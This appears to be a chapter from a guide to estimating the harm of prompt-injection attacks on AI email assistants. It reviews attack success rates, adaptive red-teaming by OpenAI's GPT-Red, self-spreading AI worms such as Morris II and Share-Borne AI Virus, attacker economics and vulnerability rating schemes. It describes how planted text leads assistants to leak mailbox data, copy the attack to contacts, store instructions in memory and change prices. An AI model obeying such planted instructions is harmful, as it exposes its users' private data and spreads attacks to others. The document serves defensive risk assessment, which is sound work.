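### What the published figures count

The same set of attacks can have two very different success rates, depending on what is counted. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI models, Zou reports a 100% attack success rate and also one violation every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% presumably means that attackers eventually broke every agent. In a month-long contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The rate per attempt is closer to the one needed for the running example, although contestants keep trying new texts and an attacker would send everyone the same one.

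OpenAI's own figures also count individual attempts. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, and the failure rate is successful attacks divided by queries to the model under attack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers the models used in the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the company reported that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%. Sol also scored 99.99% on following its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. A rater who wrongly used that score for an email attack would put the failure rate at 0.01% instead of 2.87% and underestimate the number of victims by a factor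 of almost 300.

Outside testers report results in other units. For the Astra card, Gray Swan tested the model on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests and estimated the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and only 1,179 people succeeded at least once. The contest may also have included jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so its figures may not describe planted text alone. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), a test from the AI security vendor Alice, counts how many of 147 workplace scenarios each of eight models failed.

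| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Successful attacks per query | 0.21% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | Successful attacks per query | 2.87% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna | Successful attacks per query | 4.20% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-5.6 Sol | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, November contest | Successful attempts per user message, by model | 0.3% to 11.4% |
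| Cohen and Simon Segal, frontier models | Scenarios failed | More than half |

The formula for repeated attempts does not reliably convert one test's per-attempt rate into the other's rate within 15 attempts. For Astra, it converts 0.21% to 3.1%, but Gray Swan found 8.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it converts 3.77% to 44%, but Gray Swan found 27%. The conversion is too low for one model and too high for the other because the tests also used different attacks and scenarios.

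Some developers have published much less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared safety documents from four companies, the latest from May 2026. Only Anthropic reported how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google gave no injection results. OpenAI has improved its reporting since then, but a rater may still have no published results to use for some products.

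### Why fixed tests flatter the model

A test with a fixed set of attacks measures how well a model resists those attacks. The developer can train against similar ones, and the attacks don't change in response. But an attacker can open an account with the same assistant, try different texts on a private mailbox for weeks, and send victims only the one that works best.

In OpenAI's tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that human attackers found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios in one test of GPT-5.1. Against the same model in the same scenarios, GPT-Red, which sends an attack, observes the response and tries again, succeeded in 84%. In a separate trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine and then used its attacks on the real one. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50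 and cancel another customer's order.

Several groups of researchers found in 2025 that defences that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed test often failed once the attacker adapted to them. Zou also argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security.

Even the newest figures warrant caution. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train the models that it then tested with GPT-Red, so the 99.79% partly measures resistance to an attacker the models had trained against. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks come from contests in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so nobody wrote them to target Astra. NIST, which helped analyse one of Gray Swan's contests, found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Attacks collected from older and weaker models may therefore be a poor test of a stronger one.

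On the other hand, most criminals can't match GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, and keeps it internal. A spammer with a few weeks and an ordinary account would probably do worse, at least until attackers have similarly strong tools.

### Defences behind the model

Developers reply that the model is only one of several defences. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes OpenAI's account from March 2026, which compares these attacks to attempts to deceive an employee. On that view, some will always succeed, so the system should limit what a deceived model can do. Sophisticated attacks got past the model about half the time, but the system had other safeguards. One checks whether a link would send out private data and, if so, blocks it or asks the user.

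That check targets the kind of link in the running example. If it caught nine out of ten of these links, the number of victims would fall from 500 to 50, even if the model obeyed as often as before. A rating based on the model alone would then be ten times too high for the product.

There is good evidence that such layers help, but not always by much. In the Anthropic results that SuperAlign reproduces, safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. OpenAI tested the effect of telling its models when to ask for confirmation, using difficult workplace tasks that could go wrong without any attacker. Unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the instructions and 4.5% with them. Confirmations seem to reduce unauthorised purchases more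 than leaks, perhaps because a model can more easily recognise that a purchase needs approval.

The best way to account for these layers is to test the whole product with its defences on. The measured rate then already includes the link check, so the rater should not multiply by a separate figure for it. If the rater has only a test of the bare model, the link check needs its own step in the attack tree, with a probability measured on links from successful attacks. A general figure for how many bad links the check catches may be too optimistic, since a patient attacker will choose a text that gets past both the model and the check.

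### How well the evidence supports 0.05

Until someone tests the product in the running example, published results give only a rough range. GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% would mean 287 victims, so 0.05 is a believable middle value. Astra's 0.21% suggests a low value of 0.002, or 20 victims. The older Claude model's 17.8% for single attempts suggests a high value of 0.2, or 2,000 victims, for a weaker model or an attacker who has practised. The high value is 100 times the low one, compared with a factor of 15 for the click rate.

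Testing the actual email can quickly narrow the estimated range. If the link appears in 20 of 400 summaries, each from a different mailbox and with the product's normal defences on, the range narrows to 0.033–0.076. That range applies only to the text and product version tested, so the tester should repeat the test after every model update, and give a skilled attacker a week or two to improve the text before settling on a high value.

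Once a team has done this, the click rate becomes the less certain of the two figures. Testing another 1,600 summaries would narrow the estimated number of victims from 330–760 to 410–600, but uncertainty about the click rate alone could still put the total anywhere from 100 to 1,500. The team would learn more by spending that time on a test with users.

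## Adding up the harm across millions of users

The attack in the running example has a 0.0005 chance of succeeding against any one account. To estimate the total harm, a rater multiplies:

Expected harm = people reached × chance per person × harm per victim

The people reached are everyone the attacker emails before somebody fixes the flaw. One million emails produce 500 victims, and 100 million produce 50,000. If we also assume that the average victim loses $100, total losses are $50,000 in the first case and $5 million in the second.

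The time until the fix matters as much as the other factors. If the attacker emails a million new accounts every day and the vendor takes ten days to stop the attack, there will be 5,000 victims. Stopping it in five days would halve the harm, and so would halving the click rate.

"Expected" here means the average over many campaigns of the same kind. A single campaign may come nowhere near that average.

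### Failures that users share

The 0.05 in the running example could mean that the planted text works in one mailbox out of 20, with each mailbox independent of the others. But millions of users share the same model, so it could also mean that there is a 5% chance the text works on everyone. The expected number of victims is the same:

0.05 × (1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

If failures are independent, chance alone will rarely take the number of victims outside 456 to 544. If the model fails for all users together, there is a 95% chance of no victims and a 5% chance of about 10,000, so the total will never be close to 500.

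The difference matters to a firm whose 10,000 staff all receive the email. It can expect five victims either way, but its chance of having at least one is very different:

| | Calculation | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 − 0.9995^10,000 | About 99% |
| The model's failure shared | 0.05 × (1 − 0.99^10,000) | About 5% |

Independent failures are worse for the firm if a single leaked password would let the attacker into its network. Shared failures are worse if the firm could cope with five leaks but not with the hundred or so it would get when the text works. They are also worse for an insurer that covers many such firms, because all the claims would arrive at once.

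The 5% also overstates the protection in the shared case. If the attacker tests the texts beforehand and sends one that works, the number to plan for is 10,000. Even without testing, if 20 attackers each send a different text, and each text has an independent 5% chance of working on everyone, there is a 64% chance that at least one text works.

Real products probably fall between the two cases. If success rates in tests vary little between mailboxes but a lot between texts, most of the failure is shared across mailboxes.

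### Carrying the uncertainty through

The four probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the mail provider knows the delivery rate, but each of the other three could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The click rate, for example, would have a 95% range of 0.033 to 0.3.

If all three were three times too low, the attack would have 13,500 victims, and if all three were three times too high, it would have about 19. Neither is likely when the errors are independent, because some of them will usually cancel out. A common way to allow for this is to treat each probability as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The combined factor is then:

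3^√3 ≈ 6.7

Dividing and multiplying 500 by 6.7 gives a range of about 75 to 3,350 victims. For 100 million emails, the range is 7,500 to 335,000.

The average of a log-normal range is higher than its middle value. Here the true figure is as likely to be above 500 as below it, but it can be thousands above and only hundreds below, so the average is about 800. A rater who multiplies three middle values and calls the result "expected victims" therefore understates the expected harm by more than a third.

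The range depends on which steps somebody has measured:

| What the rater knows about the model's obedience | Range for 1 million emails |
|---|---|
| Only published tests, wrong by up to a factor of 10 | 31 to 8,000 |
| A rough estimate, wrong by up to a factor of 3 | 75 to 3,350 |
| A test of 400 summaries, wrong by up to a factor of 1.5 | 100 to 2,500 |

Testing the model helps a lot at first, but the other two steps keep the range wide. The errors may also be related, because a rater who overestimates how much people use the assistant may also overestimate how much they trust its links. If so, the range widens towards the extremes of 19 and 13,500.

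A range this wide is still useful for comparing flaws. If the click rate is 0.1, removing the need to click multiplies the number of victims by ten, whatever the rates for summaries and obedience are. Errors in the estimated rates for steps that two attacks share cancel out when the attacks are compared, so a team can often be confident about which flaw to fix first without knowing how many people either would hurt.

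### Spread from one victim to the next

So far, the attacker has sent every email. Some planted texts also make the assistant pass them on. Suppose each victim's assistant emails a copy to 200 contacts, and each contact has the usual 0.0005 chance of becoming a victim. Each victim then leads to 200 × 0.0005 = 0.1 new ones. The first 500 lead to 50 more, those lead to 5, and the total is:

500 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 556

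The 0.1 is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. An attack dies out if its reproduction number is below 1, and tends to grow until it runs short of new people if the number is above 1.

A victim's contacts may be easier to attack than strangers. Mail from someone the recipient knows is more likely to get past filters, and in an experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, people were 4.5 times as likely to fall for it. If the assistant can send email on its own, the planted text may also be able to spread without a click.

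| Version | Chance per contact | New cases per case | Total for each original case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chances as for strangers | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All copies arrive and 45% of people click | 0.0045 | 0.9 | 10 |
| The assistant sends the copies without a click | 0.005 | 1 | No fixed limit |

In the last version, each mailbox that spreads the text leads on average to one more, so the attack roughly sustains itself until it reaches people who already have the email. If users had to approve the outgoing messages, and did so as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the reproduction number would fall only to about 0.86, and each original case would still lead to a total of seven.

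Shared failures make even the first row less reassuring. If there is a 5% chance that the text works on everyone, the average of 0.1 combines a 95% chance of 0 with a 5% chance of 2. An attack that seems certain to die out could therefore double at each round, and an attacker who tests the text first can make sure that it does. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI systems that trade in financial markets, makes the related point that when every agent runs the same model, none are more resistant than the others, so none slow the spread. It adds that a tenfold drop in the success rate does not reduce the spread if each message reaches ten times as many agents.

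Researchers have shown since 2023 that such attacks can work in a laboratory. Greshake and colleagues mocked up a chat application that read an email and sent it on to every contact. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a fuller version called Morris II, named after the internet worm of 1988. They tested it on an email application they had written, running on virtual machines. The application processed incoming mail automatically, so the attack worked without the user even asking for a summary.

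*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results from a later version of *Here Comes The AI Worm*. In one set-up, about one in five of the messages an infected assistant wrote compromised a new assistant. If every message went to a different uninfected assistant, an infected assistant would need to send about five messages to infect one other on average, which is a reproduction number of 1. Copying errors didn't reliably stop the spread. After 20 hops from one assistant to the next, the worm's text still copied itself and did its damage almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

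Later experiments used software that people actually run. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked isolated copies of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users install themselves. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and spread over up to five hops. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a zero-click attack that spreads between different agent frameworks, so mixing products is not a complete defence.

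*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes the experiment closest to everyday office work. The assistants couldn't contact each other, but their simulated users asked them to read, write and edit files and passed those files on to colleagues, so the attack needed only ordinary use. An assistant that read a planted file could store the instructions in its long-term memory. When it later wrote an unrelated file, it sent that file through the attacker's server, which added a copy of the planted text.

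In simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and 90–100% of those running two other models. Each assistant infected early on passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others. That number later fell below 1 because few uninfected assistants remained. Assistants that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal at least 69% of the time, but uninfected assistants rarely came across such a file, which slowed the spread.

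These results probably overstate the danger to a product with good defences. All the assistants in each simulation used the same model, the researchers had tuned the planted text for that model, and the software didn't screen what went into memory. Finding a text that worked on Luna took 4,002 development runs. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, although they don't take this as evidence that it is immune.

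Cases also vary widely around the average. More than half of the infected assistants (53%) infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the spread. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 of a possible 60 time steps. In the running example, a rater should therefore ask about the largest contact lists as well as the average. A victim whose assistant could write to a mailing list of 20,000 people would lead to ten new victims, even at the original rate of 0.0005.

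OpenAI has also encountered self-copying injections. It disclosed in September that its attacking model, GPT-Red, had found them in simulated environments (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations. GPT-Red found the injections during training, so an attacker with a similar tool might find them too.

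### Many small losses and one large one

The third factor in the formula, harm per victim, varies even more than the probabilities do. Most of the 500 victims would lose little, since a fragment of an ordinary inbox is of little use to a stranger. But if one victim in 1,000 had text whose exposure would cost $1 million, such as the terms of a merger, a campaign would have an average of 0.5 such victims. That would add $500,000 to the $50,000 lost by everyone else, for an average of $550,000 per campaign. About 61% of campaigns would have no such victim and would cause only about $50,000 in losses, while the rest would cause more than $1 million.

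An attacker who wants the terms of a merger would target a few people likely to know them rather than email a million strangers. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains that an attacker who puts effort into each target reaches far fewer people, so the targets must be worth more than average and the attacker must be able to identify them. Chief executives are easy to identify because their job titles are public.

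Suppose the attacker writes 20 separate emails to one executive. If each email persuades the executive to click 54% of the time, as in the spear-phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, and the other probabilities stay the same, each has a chance of:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.54 = 0.0027

If the 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 5.3%. With $1 million at stake, the expected loss is about $53,000, almost the same as the combined small losses from the mass campaign.

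The two attacks need different defences. A filter that detects a million copies of the same email won't catch 20 unique ones. Blocking outside links in the assistants used by a company's directors might prevent most of the targeted harm, but would hardly change the number of victims in the mass campaign. A team that adds the two expected losses together can't tell from the total which defence to prioritise.

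It makes more sense to rate mass campaigns and targeted attacks separately. For a mass campaign, the rater gives the number of victims and the typical loss. For a targeted attack, the rater gives the chance that a determined attacker succeeds against a chosen target, and the loss if they do. Some harm is also hard to convert into dollars. A $100 average doesn't capture the harm to a person whose abusive former partner learns their new address, so the rating should describe the harm as well as estimate its dollar value.

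### Whether the attack pays

All these estimates assume that somebody launches the attack. Most possible attacks never happen, and Florêncio and Herley (2011) offer an economic explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* An attack that works in a particular case can still lose money on average. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

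Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a criminal who wants money will attack only if the average gain, counting failures as well as successes, is greater than the cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and converting stolen access into cash. Getting the cash is often the hard part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password also needs someone to receive the money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Herley cites an estimate that the owners of a network responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned only $2.7 million from it.

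In the running example, the attacker spends $2,000 and gets private text from 500 people, so the text must bring in more than $4 per victim to make a profit. With 75 victims, the low end of the range, it must bring in about $27 per victim. A random piece of someone's inbox may be worth less than either amount, and someone has to read all the text to determine its value.

Finding valuable victims gets harder as they become rarer. Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that false positives, which make many detection technologies unworkable, are a problem for attackers too. For an attacker, a false positive is someone who takes effort to attack and yields nothing. In the 2016 paper's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to profit, so the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times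 as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Few signs are that good, so attackers leave alone most of the people they could profitably rob.

This is a strong argument against treating every demonstrated attack as imminent, but it applies mainly to attacks that need work for each victim. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, and argues that everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks. The running example is scalable because sending twice as many emails costs little more. By contrast, the false security warning that Figueroa describes needs a person or software to answer the phone when a victim calls.

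Cheap automation changes the economics of work that used to need a person. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals have had to choose between one crude attack on millions of people and careful work on a few. A language model can do some of that careful work for every victim.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company. Inexpensive models found more than 600 passwords for $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee. An older scanning tool cost $1.50, but found about half as many and raised more false alarms. A stronger model, given each employee's emails, inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Running that search on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars,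 and the researchers accepted that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. They expected prices to keep falling, as a smaller model was already better than GPT-4 at finding passwords and cost a hundredth as much.

A small change in the cost of reading stolen texts can determine whether the attack in the running example is profitable. Suppose one stolen text in 200 is worth $1,000 to the attacker, so the 500 texts bring in $2,500 on average.

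| Who reads the stolen text | Cost of reading | Total cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, at $5 per text | $2,500 | $4,500 | −$2,000 |
| A language model, at 1 cent per text | $5 | $2,005 | +$495 |

An attacker can still profit when the model makes mistakes. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempts fail because of model errors, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. A company using the same model to answer customers might find that error rate unacceptable.

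Automation doesn't remove every obstacle in Herley's account. A model that finds a bank password still can't make the bank's transfers irreversible. The Enron experiment measured the cost of finding secrets but didn't measure what a criminal could earn from them, and passwords were more common in emails from the Enron period than they are now. It therefore seems reasonable to lower the estimated chance of an attack when it requires a lot of human work that software can't do, but not merely because each victim is worth little to the attacker.

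That adjustment belongs in likelihood. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will send the emails before the flaw is fixed, the expected number of victims falls from 500 to 50, but the harm to each victim stays the same. Economics is also little help in predicting attackers who aren't after money. A stalker or a spy doesn't need to make a profit, and victims can suffer without anyone gaining. Herley mentions a journalist whose attackers put in hours of work that would have been hard to turn into cash, and wiped several of his devices.

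### Fixes that reach everyone

Herley points out that a mass campaign is hard to hide. The vendor of a hosted assistant can respond by changing its own servers, which protects every user at once, including those who already have the email in their inbox.

Suppose the attacker in the running example sends all the emails on one day, and the summary requests are spread evenly over the following week. If the vendor blocks the link after two days, two-sevenths of the requests will have happened, and there will be about 143 victims instead of 500. If users instead had to install the fix themselves, and a tenth of those still unprotected did so each day from then on, there would be about 406 victims.

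A fast fix also makes the attack less likely to turn a profit. With 143 victims, the attacker needs $14 from each to recover the $2,000, up from $4. A new planted text would cost another $1,500, and the vendor might block it just as quickly.

OpenAI relies partly on speed. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated attacks to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals exploit them. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams. A rater should therefore estimate how long each new version of an attack will last, and shouldn't assume the first patch ends the harm.

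Users who run their own assistants don't get this protection automatically. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's existing option to isolate the assistant from the rest of the computer completely stopped their attack, but none of the public configurations they examined had the critical controls switched on. A defence reduces the number of victims only among the people who use it, however well it works in tests.

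A fix by one vendor also doesn't remove copies of the planted text elsewhere. *Share-Borne AI Virus* warns that clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end an outbreak, because the next infected file can start it again. A vendor that hosts its model could train it to ignore the text, but a colleague with a different assistant might still open the same file.

The benefit of a quick fix depends most on somebody noticing the attack. A million identical emails will probably produce complaints, unusual traffic or a report from a researcher within days, but twenty emails to one executive may produce none of these. A rater who assumes a two-day fix for the mass campaign therefore shouldn't assume one for the targeted attack.

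## Rating methods written for AI systems

Estimating the number of victims requires delivery rates, click rates and model tests, none of which a vendor usually has on the day a report arrives. Several organisations have written quicker methods for AI systems. Microsoft grades flaws with a severity table. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a formula called AIVSS that adds to a CVSS score. Nassi and colleagues rated their attacks on Gemini with a risk matrix. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, where users get a model to do something its developer tried to prevent.

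| Method | User cooperation | Number of steps | Chance that the model obeys | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity table | Needed or not | No | Only as part of "ease of exploitation" | No |
| AIVSS | Only through the CVSS score | No | No, but unpredictable behaviour raises the score | No |
| Gemini study | One of six likelihood scores | No | No | No |
| Jailbreak scale | Not applicable, since the user is the attacker | Indirectly | Partly, since needing many retries lowers the score | No |

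### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's table grades a prompt injection by what the attacker can achieve and whether the victim has to do anything. Attacks that steal another user's data or perform privileged actions in the user's name are Critical if they are zero-click and Important if they need a click. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, but doesn't state how much that can change the grade.

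The running example rates as Important because the user has to click the link. If an image sent the data without a click, the attack would rate as Critical, provided the rater didn't count asking for a summary as user interaction.

A single cut-off makes grades consistent. Anyone who can reproduce an attack can see whether it needs a click, whereas NIST and CERT/CC disagreed on about one CVSS value in six. Researchers can also predict the grade before they send a report. If the grade depended on an estimated click rate, a researcher hoping for a larger bounty could argue for 30% and the vendor for 2%, and both could cite phishing studies.

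The disadvantage is a loss of precision, as some variations on the running example show:

| Version of the attack | Victims per million emails | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A link that 10% of people click | 500 | Important |
| Three clicks in turn, each with a 10% chance | 5 | Important |
| An approval prompt that 86% of people accept | 4,300 | Important |
| An image that loads by itself | 5,000 | Critical |
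| The same image, but the model obeys one time in 10,000 | 10 | Critical |

The last attack gets a higher grade than the approval prompt, although it has 10 victims instead of 4,300. Microsoft could correct this by considering ease of exploitation, but the grade would then depend on someone's judgement again and be harder for researchers to predict.

In the table, Microsoft also gives data theft through prompt injection the same grade whether the attacker steals someone's lunch plans or the terms of a merger. Elsewhere in the table, the grade does depend on whether the data is confidential. A flaw that lets an attacker extract what other users typed into a model is Important if the data is confidential and Low if it is general or public.

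Some attacks don't fit the theft category. In the false-warning attack on Gemini that Figueroa describes, the planted text only changes what the assistant writes, and the user later gives the information away by phone. Microsoft has a separate entry for attacks that influence a model's output, so a rater could file the attack under that entry and miss most of the harm.

Microsoft could make the cut-off more useful by stating that ordinary use, such as asking for a summary, doesn't count as interaction. Raters wouldn't have to estimate a probability, and two of them would be more likely to agree on the image attack. A click would still lower the grade.

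### OWASP's AIVSS

AIVSS (version 0.8, March 2026) is OWASP's rating method for AI agents. It is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent could also read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

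The formula starts from the CVSS score and closes part of the gap between that score and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum/10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten scores, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below gives plausible values for the assistant in the running example, assuming it can read mail but can't send it.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Running example |
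|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in critical systems | 0.5 |
| Tools | It can only read, or has no tools | It has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | It accepts only structured inputs | Everyday language directly controls its tools | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad information about them drives its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards | 1 |
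| Opacity | People can trace every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It always has the same identity | It can take on other roles | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with many agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can't change itself | It can change its tools or code | 0 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **4.5** |

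The threat multiplier is 1 if criminals are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

The running example's CVSS score of 6.5 can't go into this formula, because it comes from version 3.1 and OWASP accepts only version 4.0. Suppose the version 4.0 score is 6.0. With a demonstrated attack and no mitigation:

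Uplift = (10 − 6.0) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.746

AIVSS = (6.0 + 1.746) × 1 = 7.746, which rounds to 7.7

The result is High. The base score is an assumption, but with these factors any score from 4.6 to 8.1 would give the same result.

#### Why the order of flaws rarely changes

Let k stand for factor sum/10 × threat multiplier, and M for the mitigation factor. The formula then becomes:

AIVSS = M × (10k + (1 − k) × CVSS)

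If two flaws have the same k and M, and k is less than 1, the one with the higher CVSS score also has the higher AIVSS score before rounding. Rounding could produce a tie but couldn't reverse the order. With the running example's factors, flaws that score 4.0, 6.0 and 8.0 rise to 6.6, 7.7 and 8.9.

Most of the ten AIVSS factors describe the agent rather than the flaw, so flaws in one product should have similar factor sums. A team that ranks its own assistant's flaws by score may therefore fix them in nearly the same order with AIVSS as with CVSS. Any differences in order would have to come from the threat multiplier, the mitigation factor, or scoring only the factors relevant to each flaw, as OWASP does in some of its examples.

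The method can make more difference to a company with many products. A flaw that scores 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 9 rises to 9.4, while one that scores 7.0 in a simple tool with a factor sum of 1 rises only to 7.3. OWASP states that the process "can significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings, but only one pair changes places in its ten worked examples. A failure that spreads between agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4, overtaking an impersonation attack that rises from 7.4 to 9.3. Both are then rated Critical, and OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent.

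The AIVSS formula changes the severity bands much more than the order. CVSS puts three of the ten examples in Critical, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low, while AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. For an agent with a factor sum of 9 and a demonstrated attack, AIVSS rates any flaw with a base score of 1.8 or more as Critical unless the rater gives credit for mitigation, so the bands give a security team little help in deciding what to fix first.

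#### How AIVSS treats chance and user cooperation

OWASP recognises that a flaw in an agent may work only some of the time, and writes that assessment should move from exploitability to probability. But the AIVSS formula contains no probability, and its non-determinism factor raises the score. If the model in the running example obeyed the planted text every time, there would be 10,000 victims instead of 500, but a rater could then score non-determinism as 0, which would lower the AIVSS score from 7.7 to 7.4.

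An agent's unpredictability is a reason to distrust an estimate, because a developer can't easily test everything the agent might do. Penalising unpredictable behaviour therefore makes some sense, but the behaviour doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed.

User cooperation affects the rating mainly through the CVSS score, and OWASP scores it incorrectly in one of its examples. In that example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals over a long conversation. OWASP records active user interaction because the attacker has to take part in the conversation, but CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. The correct value is probably None, which would raise the base score above the example's 2.1.

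Strong defences have a limited effect as well. The link check that reduces the running example's victims from 500 to 50 would lower the example's score only to 6.4 if the rater called the check partial mitigation, or to 5.2 if they called it strong. OWASP set the lowest factor at 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all of an agent's risk. It describes the number as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

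OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the difference in harm between 5.0 and 6.0 isn't the same as between 9.0 and 10.0. That advice is sound, but the AIVSS formula itself averages ten factor scores, which are also ranks, like the levels in CVSS.

The breakdown of factors may be more useful than the final score. If the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises developers to focus on restricting the agent, for example by giving it fewer tools or a shorter memory, rather than on patching the flaw. This matches OpenAI's view that the system should limit what a manipulated model can do.

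### The Gemini study

Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for car security, ISO/SAE 21434, to rate the risk to one person who uses a Gemini assistant. They rate impact and likelihood separately and then combine them. The impact of an attack is the highest level it reaches on any of four scales. Three of them are shown here:

| Impact | Financial loss | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | No effect | No effect |
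| Minor | Under $100 | Data that isn't sensitive | Slight effect on the user's mental health |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | The user's rough location | Offensive messages, or lights turned off |
| Severe | Under $10,000 | Important data, such as calendar events | Windows opened, which could let in a burglar |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | Emails, passwords or live video | Danger to life |

The fourth scale covers disruption to the user's daily life, from changes that are easy to reverse up to losing control of an account. Likelihood is the average of the six scores from 0 to 3, one of which is for user interaction. An average of 2.4 or more is "very likely", and each step down covers 0.6 points. A matrix then gives the risk:

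| Likelihood | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very High | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very High |
| Moderately likely | Very Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

For the running example, the impact is Critical because the attacker gets text from the user's emails. If the other five likelihood scores match those the paper describes for a typical attack, and the click counts as an unusual interaction worth 1 point, the average is:

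(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1) ÷ 6 = 2.33

That makes the attack "likely", even though it succeeds against one account in 2,000, and it makes the risk Very High. If the attack needed no click, the interaction score would be 2, the average would be 2.5 and the risk would rise to Critical.

The label "very likely" may fit the paper's attacks better than the running example. Nassi and colleagues consider a burglar, an employer or a former friend who chooses one victim and can try repeatedly. If the victim checks their calendar through Gemini every day and the model usually follows the attacker's instructions, the label could be accurate. A rater can't check this, because the paper reports demonstrations rather than success rates.

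#### The 14 scenarios

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario twice, first as Gemini was when they tested it and then with a set of proposed defences.

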